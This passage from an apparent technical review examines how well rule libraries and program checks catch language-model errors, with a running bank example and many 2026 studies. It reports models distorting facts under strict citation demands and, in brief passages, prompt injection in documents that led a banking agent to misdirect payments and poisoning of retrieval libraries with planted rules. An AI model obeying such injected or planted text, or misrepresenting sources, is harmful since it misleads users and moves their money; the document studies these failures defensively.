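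Barbieri and colleagues obtained these results with just four encoded rules, and they do not report what share of the institution's policy those rules represent. Only the two rules about approval ever applied. Of the other two, one required isolation after a particular kind of break-in, and the other required collecting evidence before restoration. The rule format has no conditions about a person's role, so it could not express the bank's administrator rule.

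### Using rules to eliminate explanations

Rules can also narrow down a list of hypotheses without establishing that any of them is true. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes 13 ways to combine language models with rules. In one, the model only generates hypotheses. In the paper's example, a company's ledger shows 12,340 francs while its bank statement shows 12,300. The model lists possible causes, each with an amount, and the program stores them as candidates, separately from the facts. A rule then refutes every candidate whose amount isn't 40 francs, such as a 90-franc payment on the same day. The remaining candidates become questions for a person, because only the answers can establish the cause.

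In the recorded run, four of five candidates survived. One was an unrecorded deposit of the right amount, but a deposit missing from the ledger would have made the bank's figure higher than the ledger's, not lower. A second rule that checked the direction of the difference would have refuted it. Survival therefore shows only that no available test ruled the candidate out. Handschuh and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which the program assumes the candidate is true in a temporary copy of its data and keeps it only if it explains the difference and violates no constraint. They have demonstrated the basic method once but have not measured how well it works.

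A bank's rule about what people may do can eliminate only explanations in which everyone obeyed it, a restriction that doesn't apply to a rule of arithmetic like the one about the 40 francs. Suppose the limit on account 4471 has been too high for three days, and a model suggests that an administrator raised it, that support staff raised it in an emergency, or that Dana raised it. The emergency rule allows a raise for only 24 hours, so a permitted emergency raise can't explain the third day. But support staff may have raised the limit and the software may have failed to lower it again. The administrator rule forbids Dana from raising the limit, but that isn't evidence that Dana didn't.

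### When a model alone does as well

Translating rules into programs takes work, and Handschuh and colleagues found several cases in which it brought little or no benefit:

- In simulated interviews of up to 48 questions, a model with the rules in its instructions reached the right decision in at least 58 of 60 cases. The combined system was right in all 60, which was not a measurable difference.
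- In a review of five simple documents, a strong model was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the combined system, and took a third of the time.
- A small model extracted 60% of the facts correctly on its own but only 45% in the combined system. The rules required an exact quotation for every fact, and the model often had the right value but couldn't quote the source exactly.

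The advantage of rules appeared in longer tasks. With 64 questions, the model alone was right in 39 of 60 cases, and with 96 in 31 of 60, while the combined system made no errors in 770 runs. Most of these interviews were artificial, and the rules ran on Handschuh and colleagues' own software, so the length at which the combined system overtakes the model may differ elsewhere. With only five rules, the bank might get equally accurate verdicts from a good model alone. It might still want a program to keep a record of each decision or to block actions that must never happen.

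The bank could also use both the model and the program, and let either one block an action. Handschuh and colleagues cite a hackathon project that tested this on 500 invented invoices, 300 of which should not have been paid. A model alone paid 178 of the 300, and a program alone paid 89. When both had to agree, the system paid none of them but held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices. In another test, which the developers ran before adding some of the checks, the combined system paid 29 of 600 bad invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's files and did not rerun the tests.

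### Right program, wrong verdict

Even when a program runs a test correctly, its verdict is reliable only if the search returned the right rule, the test means the same as the rule, and the facts are true. If each of these conditions held in 95% of checks, independently of the others, all three would hold in only 86%. A prover does not guarantee any of them. If PropertyGPT's search misses an important property, the prover can still prove every property it receives, and its results will not show the omission.

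*NOMOS* provides unusually detailed evidence of how translations go wrong:

| Policy | Compiled rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticate the user before any action | Blocks every action until the user is authenticated, including the lookups that authenticate users | No conversation can get started |
| Get the user's confirmation before making changes | Also requires confirmation for eight actions that change nothing | The agent needs permission to check a flight's status |
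| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue | Refuses 47 of 49 requests in successful conversations |
| Basic economy flights cannot be modified | Also blocks cabin upgrades that keep the same flights | Refuses upgrades that the policy allows |
| Make only changes that the account holder requested | Treats any payment to a known payee as requested | Lets through some payments that an attacker prompted |

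Simple automatic checks caught the first two errors. The compiler checks for rules that block the only action that could satisfy them, and for confirmation rules attached to actions that change nothing. Checks of this kind repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. When the developers switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

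The third rule runs but reverses the policy. The developers found it by replaying recorded conversations and counting how often each rule would have blocked an action in a successful conversation. A bank could run the same check on last year's legitimate limit changes. If a new test rejected nearly every customer who had lowered their own limit, the translation had probably left out the rule on lowering limits.

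Neither method caught the fourth error. Comparing the rules with the hand-written standard could not reveal it either, because the standard contained the same mistake. The fifth error appeared in a test where attackers hid instructions in documents that a banking agent read. The gate stopped every payment to the attackers' own account, but in 8 of 288 trials the agent sent money to someone the customer had paid before.

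In an experiment by Handschuh and colleagues, a model drafted a rule from a single sentence of policy, and the final version passed six hidden test cases in all five runs. But they point out that a draft can pass every case and still be wrong in situations that no case covers. If the bank tested its administrator rule only on requests from customers, it would not notice that the emergency exception was missing. The way a test is worded can also let a wrong answer pass. One of their checks looks for the decision word in a model's reply, and a search for "admitted" also matches "not admitted".

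A faulty test can even lead people to a real flaw by accident. In one of the live projects that Liu and colleagues examined, a function let validators withdraw shared fees but limited only the total, so one validator could take another's share. The developers fixed this flaw. Liu and colleagues credit the discovery to a generated condition that the function failed. As printed in the paper, that condition requires the remaining fees to equal a negative number. A correct function would fail it too, so the failure was not evidence of the flaw. This case is a good reason to have a person read every counterexample.

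The last weak point is the facts that the test uses. The gate in *NOMOS* accepts facts only from the results of actions and from what the user writes, never from the agent's statements, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that a customer agreed. The gate doesn't protect against a user who lies or a database that is wrong. The bank's test for the emergency rule reads a field called `emergency`. If Sam, the support worker, fills in that field, a 12-hour raise will pass whether or not there is an emergency. The bank would have to take the value from a source that Sam doesn't control, such as the operations team's record of outages.

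## When the rule library is wrong, out of date or tampered with

Suppose the bank cut the maximum length of an emergency raise from 24 hours to 12 last month, but its library still has the old rule. Sam raises Dana's limit for 18 hours during a declared outage. The search finds the emergency rule, and the program finds the outage in the operations team's record, confirms that 18 is less than 24 and returns "supported". The search and the program both worked correctly, but the bank no longer allows an 18-hour raise. The check only tests whether a hypothesis agrees with the library, which may differ from what the bank permits.

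Libraries go wrong in several ways, and each needs a different repair:

| Fault | Example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken | Someone copied "lower" as "raise" in the lowering rule | Comparing the entry with the policy document |
| Superseded | The 24-hour emergency rule is still in the library | The dates of validity, if they are right |
| Contradictory | One rule reserves limit changes for administrators, another gives them to branch managers | Comparing rules with each other |
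| Out of scope | A rule for business accounts, whose owners set their own limits, turns up in a check of Dana's personal account | The scope field of the record |
| Planted | Someone without authority added a rule that lets cashiers raise limits | A record of who wrote and approved each entry |

Contradictory rules are especially confusing when the search returns only one of them. The verdict then depends on which rule ranked higher, so rewording the hypothesis could reverse it.

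### An outdated policy in consumer finance

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a real case at an unnamed American lender that used AI agents to check the identity of credit applicants. The compliance team dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new policy, but a person had to approve each version before the agents could use it. Until someone approved it, the agents kept retrieving the old version and requiring the extra step from exempt applicants.

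An internal audit found the fault. The agents and their monitoring software had missed it, unsurprisingly, because the agents were following the policy they had. The error was on the cautious side, but it inconvenienced customers and raised a possible problem under consumer-protection law. The paper's account isn't entirely consistent, since another passage describes the approval step as a remedy the lender introduced after the failure.

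Guda and colleagues prove that their audit procedure passes a case exactly when the case meets five conditions, one of which is that the agent used an approved policy that was in force. But the proof assumes that the labels "approved" and "in force" are correct. If the library labels a retired policy as current, a case in which the agent used that policy can still pass.

Guda and colleagues propose a remedy but do not test it. It would give the compliance team's dates priority over approval status. The program would first remove every policy outside its period of validity, then select the highest remaining version. If a newer version had arrived but nobody had approved it, the program would send the affected cases to a person instead of applying the old version. This would keep the approval step but create manual work whenever a new version was awaiting approval.

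### Why similarity search confuses versions

The filter has to come before the ranking because similarity scores are almost no help in identifying the current version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are about equally similar to a question about the deadline. Amendments can also form chains. In an example from *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026), the required grade of concrete for a station depends on documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024, with each later document changing the one before. A search returns all three without indicating which is in force.

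Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems, which are databases where AI agents keep facts between conversations. Each system received a retired policy that permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a newer policy that forbade it. Two of the systems returned the retired policy even though they had marked it as invalid, one of them only under a non-default setting. Both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario, possibly because the retired policies used more absolute wording.

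Nine language models then had to choose an action based on these results:

| Safeguard | Trials in which the agent followed the retired policy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes retired policies before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the agent saw only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which was newer. More capable models were not consistently safer. The average also covers very different scenarios. Agents followed the retired policy in 81.0% of trials when their instructions contained no rule against the harmful action, and in 12.9% when they contained one.

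The filter's perfect score depends on correct labels. When the systems had to work out from ordinary text that one policy replaced another, the best system recorded this in six of nine scenarios, and three systems recorded it in none. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that also looks for contradictory results and withholds the older one. An early version estimated a policy's age from its position in the search results. In one test it withheld the current policy and kept the retired one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. If the later version can't establish which policy is older, it keeps both and reports a conflict.

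### When an old rule still applies

Removing old rules can also remove the one that applies. A university may require a thesis from new students but let those who enrolled before 2021 graduate under the earlier rules. A bank may let existing customers keep their old terms. The filter therefore has to select the rule that governs each case, which may depend on when the customer opened the account or when the action took place.

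Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, tested searches on 12,000 artificial questions in Korean about laws, company policies, university regulations and terms of service that had changed over time. Their method combines similarity with a score for time:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × e^(−γz)

Here z measures how far the dates in the question are from those of the rule, scaled from 0 to 1. The constant γ sets the penalty for a mismatch, and α gives time more weight when the question includes a specific date. On a ranking scale from 0 to 1, keyword search scored 0.21 alone and 0.28 with this method. A strict filter on effective dates lowered the score to 0.17.

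Despite that result, the filtering that Guda and colleagues propose evidently works when the dates are right, since a filter with perfect information about dates scored 0.33, the best of all. Nam and colleagues point out that an amendment usually changes a few clauses and leaves the rest in force, so one date for a whole document is too coarse. The bank should store dates for each rule, along with any group of customers to whom an older version still applies. A time score alone would be risky for a checker, because it moves an expired rule down the list without removing it.

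### How often models follow false text

A filter can't remove a wrong rule whose dates are valid, so it matters whether the model would detect the error. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The models had to answer from five passages, or abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage had its correct answer replaced with a wrong name, date or number, they answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false detail and only 3% were correct.

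The instruction was to check whether the text was sufficient, and the altered passage was sufficient but false. Telling the models to reason step by step about sufficiency lowered the rate only to 37.8%. A bank's instruction to return "undecided" when no rule applies has the same weakness, because it can help with missing rules but does little about false ones.

Larger models also follow false text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Some of the questions were obscure, so the models had not always learned the correct answers. When Claude and GPT-5.5 first gave their own answers, they followed the false sentence about 85% of the time, and less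 often on well-known subjects.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, only on questions that all five reliably answered correctly without help. When given a document that argued for a wrong answer, the models still adopted that answer most of the time on every question set except FaithEval, which contains more blatant falsehoods. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict.

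In a second experiment, the models had to use such documents in realistic tasks like drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A checker would therefore be more likely to question an absurd rule than one with 24 in place of 12. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so some warnings never reached the user.

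### Obeying or overriding the library

A model that always follows the library repeats its errors, but letting the model override any rule that conflicts with its output brings back the hallucinations that grounding was meant to prevent. For instance, the model might reject the administrator rule because customers of most banks can change their own limits.

Which policy causes fewer errors depends on how often the library is wrong. Let w be the share of retrieved rules that are wrong, b the share of those that the model rightly overrides, and a the share of correct rules that it wrongly overrides. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

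w × b > (1 − w) × a

Suppose 2% of the rules are wrong, and the model rejects half of them but also 5% of the correct ones. Letting the model override the library would then prevent errors in 1% of cases and cause them in 4.9%. To prevent at least as many errors as it causes, the model would have to reject no more than about 1% of the correct rules.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows both sides of this tradeoff in tests of a method that weighs the supplied text against the model's own knowledge. When documents had been altered, a Qwen model scored 35.6 points higher with the method than when it simply read the text, and a Llama model scored 16.4 points higher. But on questions about housing law, where the models' own knowledge was wrong 60% of the time, Qwen did worse with the method at its planned setting than without it. Trusting the text more fixed this, and would probably help with a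 bank's private policy too.

Setiawan found a similar drawback. One safeguard asked the model the same question again without any passages, and abstained if it confidently gave a different answer. This reduced answers based on altered passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the models also answered fewer questions when the passages were correct (33.4%, down from 79.3%). A second safeguard used another model to check whether any passage contradicted the unaided answer. It did about as well on altered passages (14.0%) and kept more of the normal answers (54.7%), but it failed when the model's memory contained the same error as the passage. In one combination of model and questions, the model had no confident unaided answer 95% of the time, so neither safeguard had much effect, and a bank should expect the same with its private rules.

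In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had the model write out the answer implied by the text it was given, write out its own answer, compare the two, identify the claim behind any conflict and then decide. On 2,250 questions with misleading text, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 63.0% of the time with ordinary instructions, 73.5% when told to override text that contradicted established facts, and 78.1% with the full procedure. Gemini had written the misleading text, which may have affected the results, and three Claude models gained only 2 to 5 points. For text with altered dates or times, the improvement was within the margin of error (68.8% to 71.3%), so the procedure may not help much with outdated rules.

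A bank can avoid much of the dilemma by keeping the verdict separate from any doubt about the rule. The checker would apply the rule as written, cite its version, and report in a separate field if the rule looks wrong or conflicts with another. Someone with authority over the policy would decide whether to correct the rule, and the bank could wait for that decision before taking any action that can't be undone. Since Luo and colleagues found that models often leave such doubts out of their answers, the checker should ask for them explicitly.

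### Planted rules

An attacker may tamper with a library. Setiawan cites 2025 experiments by Zou and colleagues in which a few planted texts misled a model more than 90% of the time on two public sets of questions. The experiments show that the threat is serious where outsiders can add text to a collection, but they don't measure the risk to a library that only a few employees can edit.

The search offers little protection, because it scores relevance and a false rule can be as relevant as a true one. In other work that Setiawan cites, telling models to be skeptical of the retrieved text helped capable models, but the effect depended on how well the model could reason. Keeping unauthorized rules out of the library is safer. Shen and colleagues describe systems that attach a cryptographic signature to each entry when someone writes it, so that a program can reject entries from unauthorized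 sources. Such a signature wouldn't expose the bank's old 24-hour rule, because the bank did write it. It also wouldn't stop an employee who abuses their permission to edit the library.

Requiring a second person to approve each change makes that abuse harder, but approval also delayed the new policy at the lender. The bank could let one compliance officer suspend a rule immediately but still require a second approval for its replacement. Suspending a rule would make every case that depends on it undecided. An attacker with that officer's account could then cause delays but couldn't grant anyone new permissions.

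### Keeping the library correct

If each rule's record includes its source and version, a reviewer can trace a bad edit and undo it. Finding out whether an edit has broken something else is harder. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this at the bank BMO, where an AI agent audits the financial documents that people submit with mortgage applications. The agent follows more than 100 written procedures, which a language model derived from 78 policy documents. Each procedure links to the policy clauses it is based on.

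In ESCROW, a language model compares the policy with the procedures, lists every clause whose required behavior no procedure exercises, and drafts a test case for each. It does the same for amendments. In the example bank, this could reveal that the library has an emergency rule but no rule that ends the raise after 24 hours. Corrections from human reviewers also become test cases, each with the result the agent should have reached.

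Language models then propose changes to the procedures, which a compliance officer can read as marked-up text. A program tests each proposal and accepts it only if, for every category of case,

new pass rate ≥ (1 − ε) × pass rate at the start of the round

with ε normally set to 5%. Testing each category separately matters because a higher total can hide a decline in one area. In one round, the rule rejected four of nine proposals for this reason. The comparison always goes back to the start of the round, since a loss of 5% at each of ten successive steps would leave only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original pass rate.

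The system also keeps the cases it has already solved and retests a sample of them after later changes. Shu and colleagues tested this by replaying four successive 15-day periods of feedback. The pass rate on past cases stayed near 84% with retesting, but fell from 85.7% to 70% without it as new edits undid old repairs. On cases that neither version had seen, the version with retesting did only about 3 points better, which could be due to chance.

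ESCROW passed 80.0% of 210 new cases, compared with 60.0% for procedures that experts had edited by hand and 23.3% for the unedited ones. A case counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded, so a bank that runs each check once should expect lower pass rates.

Regression cases need maintenance too. When the bank shortens emergency raises to 12 hours, a stored case in which an 18-hour raise should pass becomes wrong, and it could block the edit that corrects the library. Whoever changes a rule should review the expected results of every case linked to it. Test cases drafted from the policy also can't show that the policy is mistaken. If the compliance team had typed 120 hours instead of 12, the model would draft a case in which a 100-hour raise should pass, and the faulty rule would pass the test.

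## How much hallucination the check removes

Each step of the check lets some false hypotheses through, and the losses multiply. Suppose a model proposes 100 hypotheses about what the bank permits, and 40 of them are false. For 80% of the false ones, the library contains a rule that contradicts them (coverage). When it does, the search returns that rule 85% of the time (recall), and the checker then applies it correctly 90% of the time. The share of false hypotheses that the check catches is

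0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.612

or about 61%. That is 24.5 of the 40, so 15.5 get through. If the check also wrongly rejects 5% of the 60 true hypotheses, 57 of those remain. The false share of the accepted hypotheses is then

15.5 / (15.5 + 57) ≈ 21%

compared with 40% before the check. A perfect search and perfect application would still catch only the 80% that the library covers. Eight false hypotheses would get through, and 8 / (8 + 57), or about 12%, of the accepted ones would be false.

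In general, if f is the share of hypotheses that are false at the start, d the share of those that the check catches, and e the share of true ones that it wrongly rejects, then

false share after the check = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − e)]

The result depends heavily on f. The same check would leave a false share of about 4% if the model got 10 hypotheses in 100 wrong, and 62% if it got 80 wrong.

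These figures assume that the bank accepts every hypothesis the check doesn't contradict, including the undecided ones. It could instead accept only those the check supports. Suppose the check supports 61% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones. The bank would then accept about 37 true hypotheses and 2 false ones, so about 5% of the accepted hypotheses would be false. But about 34 hypotheses would be undecided, and someone would have to investigate them or give them up. How much the check can achieve therefore depends largely on how many undecided hypotheses the bank can investigate or give up.

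### Which step to improve first

| Improvement | False hypotheses caught | False share of those accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 21% |
| Perfect application | 68% | 18% |
| Perfect recall | 72% | 16% |
| Perfect coverage | 77% | 14% |
| Perfect recall and application | 80% | 12% |

The lowest factor has the most room for improvement, and adding a point to it also raises the share caught the most. One more point of coverage raises that share by 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.77 points, while one more point of application raises it by 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.68 points. These differences are small, so the effort each improvement takes matters more. Coverage improves only when someone decides what the policy is and writes it down. Recall can be much easier to improve because a model can check a small library rule by rule, so the bank should probably start with recall.

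### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that the three rates are independent. Multiplying them is always correct if the bank measures each one on the false hypotheses that reached that step. But the bank will probably take the rates from separate tests, and then their product may be wrong.

Suppose half of all hypotheses concern common matters, for which coverage is 1.00, recall 0.95 and application 0.95. The other half concern unusual matters, for which coverage is 0.60, recall 0.75 and application 0.85. The averages are still 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The check catches 90% of false hypotheses about common matters but only 38% of those about unusual ones. If false hypotheses were evenly divided between the two, the check would catch 64%, slightly more than the simple calculation predicts. But a model is more likely to be wrong about unusual matters. If three quarters of the false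 hypotheses concerned unusual matters, the check would catch 51%, and the false share would be 25% instead of 21%.

The calculation also assumes that one rule settles each hypothesis, that the library is correct and that the checker has the right facts. If a verdict needs both a rule and its exception, recall must count only the searches that find both.

### What the check does to each kind of hallucination

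An invented rule is the easiest kind of hallucination to remove. Park, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology*, had Gemini 3 Pro explain how nine weeks of low-dose radiation had changed the appearance of human retinal cells. Each hypothesis had to cite, by identifier, at least one measurement and one retrieved item, such as a passage from a paper. A program checked the identifiers against the list the model had received. If any didn't match, the model had to try again, up to three times. None of the 136 resulting hypotheses had an invalid reference.

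A reference can be valid even if the source doesn't support the claim. Park and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compared each biological process the model proposed with the cell features that had changed most. For example, a process resembling cell aging should make cells larger. On average, the proposed process should affect only 43% of those features. The best result at the weakest dose of radiation was 24%, and the best at the strongest was 89%. These percentages aren't accuracy rates, because Park and colleagues wrote the list of expected features themselves and weak doses cause faint changes. Still, the references were all valid at every dose, so checking them didn't reveal the poor fit at the weakest one.

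*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters by 19 October 2026, 933 of which involved a real authority that didn't support the claim it was cited for. A checker can catch such citations only by comparing the source's text with the claim.

That comparison produces many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly three in five of its warnings were wrong. All five models tested had trouble with the subtler errors.

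The check doesn't remove invented facts about the case. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that asks a helper function for more memory. GPT-4o saw the function but not the helper. It assumed that the helper would return an empty result if the request failed, as the standard version does, and reported a fault. The helper actually stops the program when a request fails, so the fault can't occur. A library rule such as "always check that a memory request succeeded" would have seemed to confirm the false report.

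Some security systems search a library of known flaws for code similar to the code under review. Li and colleagues point out that similar code doesn't necessarily have the same flaw. They instead gave 13 models the surrounding code for 400 pairs of flawed and repaired programs. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 67% of the time, whereas many earlier tests without surrounding code had found accuracy close to chance. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because they penalized false alarms only when they were about the known flaw.

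In the same experiment, the model had overlooked the repair in only about 9.5% of the false alarms on repaired code. Most were invalid inferences, in which the model identified the repair but wrongly concluded that it was incomplete. A program or a second reader might have caught these errors, but more text wouldn't have helped.

Suppose 10 of the 40 false hypotheses in the opening calculation rest on invented facts, and the checker consults only the rules. It then misses those 10 and catches 61% of the other 30, or about 18. After the check, 27.5% of the remaining hypotheses are false, rather than 21%.

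### Legal research tools

Some of the most careful measurements come from commercial tools that search legal databases and write answers with citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't choose ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without proper citations as incomplete.

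| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search. But Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate largely because it did not give complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI answered, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

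The tools showed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could look for the causes of each hallucination. A hallucinated answer could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis | Westlaw | Practical Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

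Lexis, for instance, answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" from a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Westlaw often retrieved useful documents but described them incorrectly. One answer stated that a court had recognized users' rights over what they made in a computer game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. Lexis would first need better search, while Westlaw would first need to apply its search results more accurately.

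The tools have changed since then, and a newer test doesn't show by how much. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three other legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions about American law. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of one another, so the specialized tools had no large advantage over ChatGPT. But *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing from the test. Accuracy made up only half of the overall score, so the score can't be converted into a hallucination rate.

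### When the right text is missing

Giving a model text can make it less willing to abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, compared models with and without retrieved passages:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Fewer abstentions are welcome if the passages contain the answer. Joren and colleagues therefore separated passages with enough information for a definite answer from those without. When the information was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, but they also answered 35–62% of the questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing between a few options. Such correct answers are useful in a question-answering service, but in a bank's checker they would still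 be hallucinations because no rule supports them.

To reduce wrong answers, Joren and colleagues combined the model's confidence in its answer with a second model's judgment of whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. If the combined score was too low, the system abstained. Among the questions the system did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less reliable, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

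These models are old, but Demir found a similar problem in October 2026. The test uses passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each passage is missing the earlier case's holding, which is the statement of what that case decided, and the model has to choose it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

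| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, made the fewest wrong choices but missed a quarter of the right holdings. The others are mostly small, cheap models that Demir ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Even so, the results show that a clearly worded option to abstain isn't enough.

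Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when a second decision model chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. On the 3,720 items in this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. Needless reviews, in which the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct answers hardly changed. To weigh the two errors, Demir uses the formula

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

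where k is how many needless reviews one wrong citation is worth. Requiring agreement avoids 9.0 wrong citations per 100 items and adds 9.7 needless reviews, so it pays off if k is greater than about 1.1. For a bank, a wrong verdict on who may raise limits would surely cost more than that.

### Strict requirements can distort facts

If a bank's checker must cite a rule for every verdict and can't return "undecided", it may alter the facts to make a rule fit.

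*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) tested this kind of pressure without any search. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to list ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where much of the best work appears at conferences. They couldn't decline or leave a field blank. Niimi ran each model with little or no reasoning and again with more.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, no reasoning → reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal → high reasoning |
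| --- | --- | --- |
| Real work, but not a journal article | 74.8% → 13.2% | 66.0% → 26.0% |
| Real work, falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% → 10.8% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
| Invented work | 8.0% → 10.8% | 6.0% → 12.0% |

When using reasoning, one model listed the well-known conference paper *Autoformer* as an IEEE journal article and made up the volume and page numbers. Such a distortion is harder to detect than an invented paper, because a search for the title finds a real work by the right authors.

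Niimi's conclusion that reasoning models trade honest violations for distortions describes only part of the change. The share of entries with none of the three faults rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini, so most of the reduction in violations came from better answers. The increase in invented works was small enough to be chance for GPT-5.2, though not for Gemini.

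By analogy, a checker that had to find a rule permitting Sam to raise Dana's limit might describe Dana's trip abroad as a declared outage. The emergency rule it cited and the people it named would be real, but the outage would not. The bank can reduce this risk by always letting the checker answer "undecided" and by having a program take the facts from the bank's records instead of the model's explanation.

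### Why headline reductions are hard to compare

The same result can be reported as several correct figures. In the opening calculation, the check removes 61% of the false hypotheses. It also reduces the share of accepted hypotheses that are false by 19 percentage points, or 46% in relative terms.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. In *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2024) removed some known relationships from a biological database and asked models 300 questions about whether one substance stimulates another, inhibits it or has no relation to it. Adding passages from research papers raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 47.0% to 68.7%, but that of GPT-4o only from 73.3% to 75.7%. The small model reached 56.7% just by reasoning step by step, so measuring the gain from 47.0% exaggerates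 the benefit of the search. GPT-4o improved much more, to 86.0%, when it also received related links from the database. GROUND likewise reduced access violations to zero from 78% or 35%, depending on which simpler system it is compared with.

Definitions of hallucination differ too. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, but Magesh and colleagues note that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Xiong and colleagues measured hallucination by the share of reasoning steps that the database could confirm. With a larger Llama model, their full system was more accurate than ordinary retrieval (79.3% versus 73.3%), but a smaller share of its reasoning steps could be confirmed (31% versus 35%).

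Counting an answer as hallucinated if it contains any false claim penalizes long answers. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, which may explain part of the gap between their hallucination rates.

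Gaps in the reference library can also inflate the measured hallucination rate. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) collected 400 answers to questions about Ukrainian law from four models and looked up every statute they cited in a database built from court decisions. With an early version of the database, 15–21% of the citations seemed to be invented. With a much larger version made ten weeks later, the figure for the same answers fell to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the models changed. All 54 citations flagged by the early version were real. The larger version flagged four, of which two were certainly invented, one was real and one might have been a repealed provision. Even with the larger version, the differences between the models were too small to be statistically reliable.

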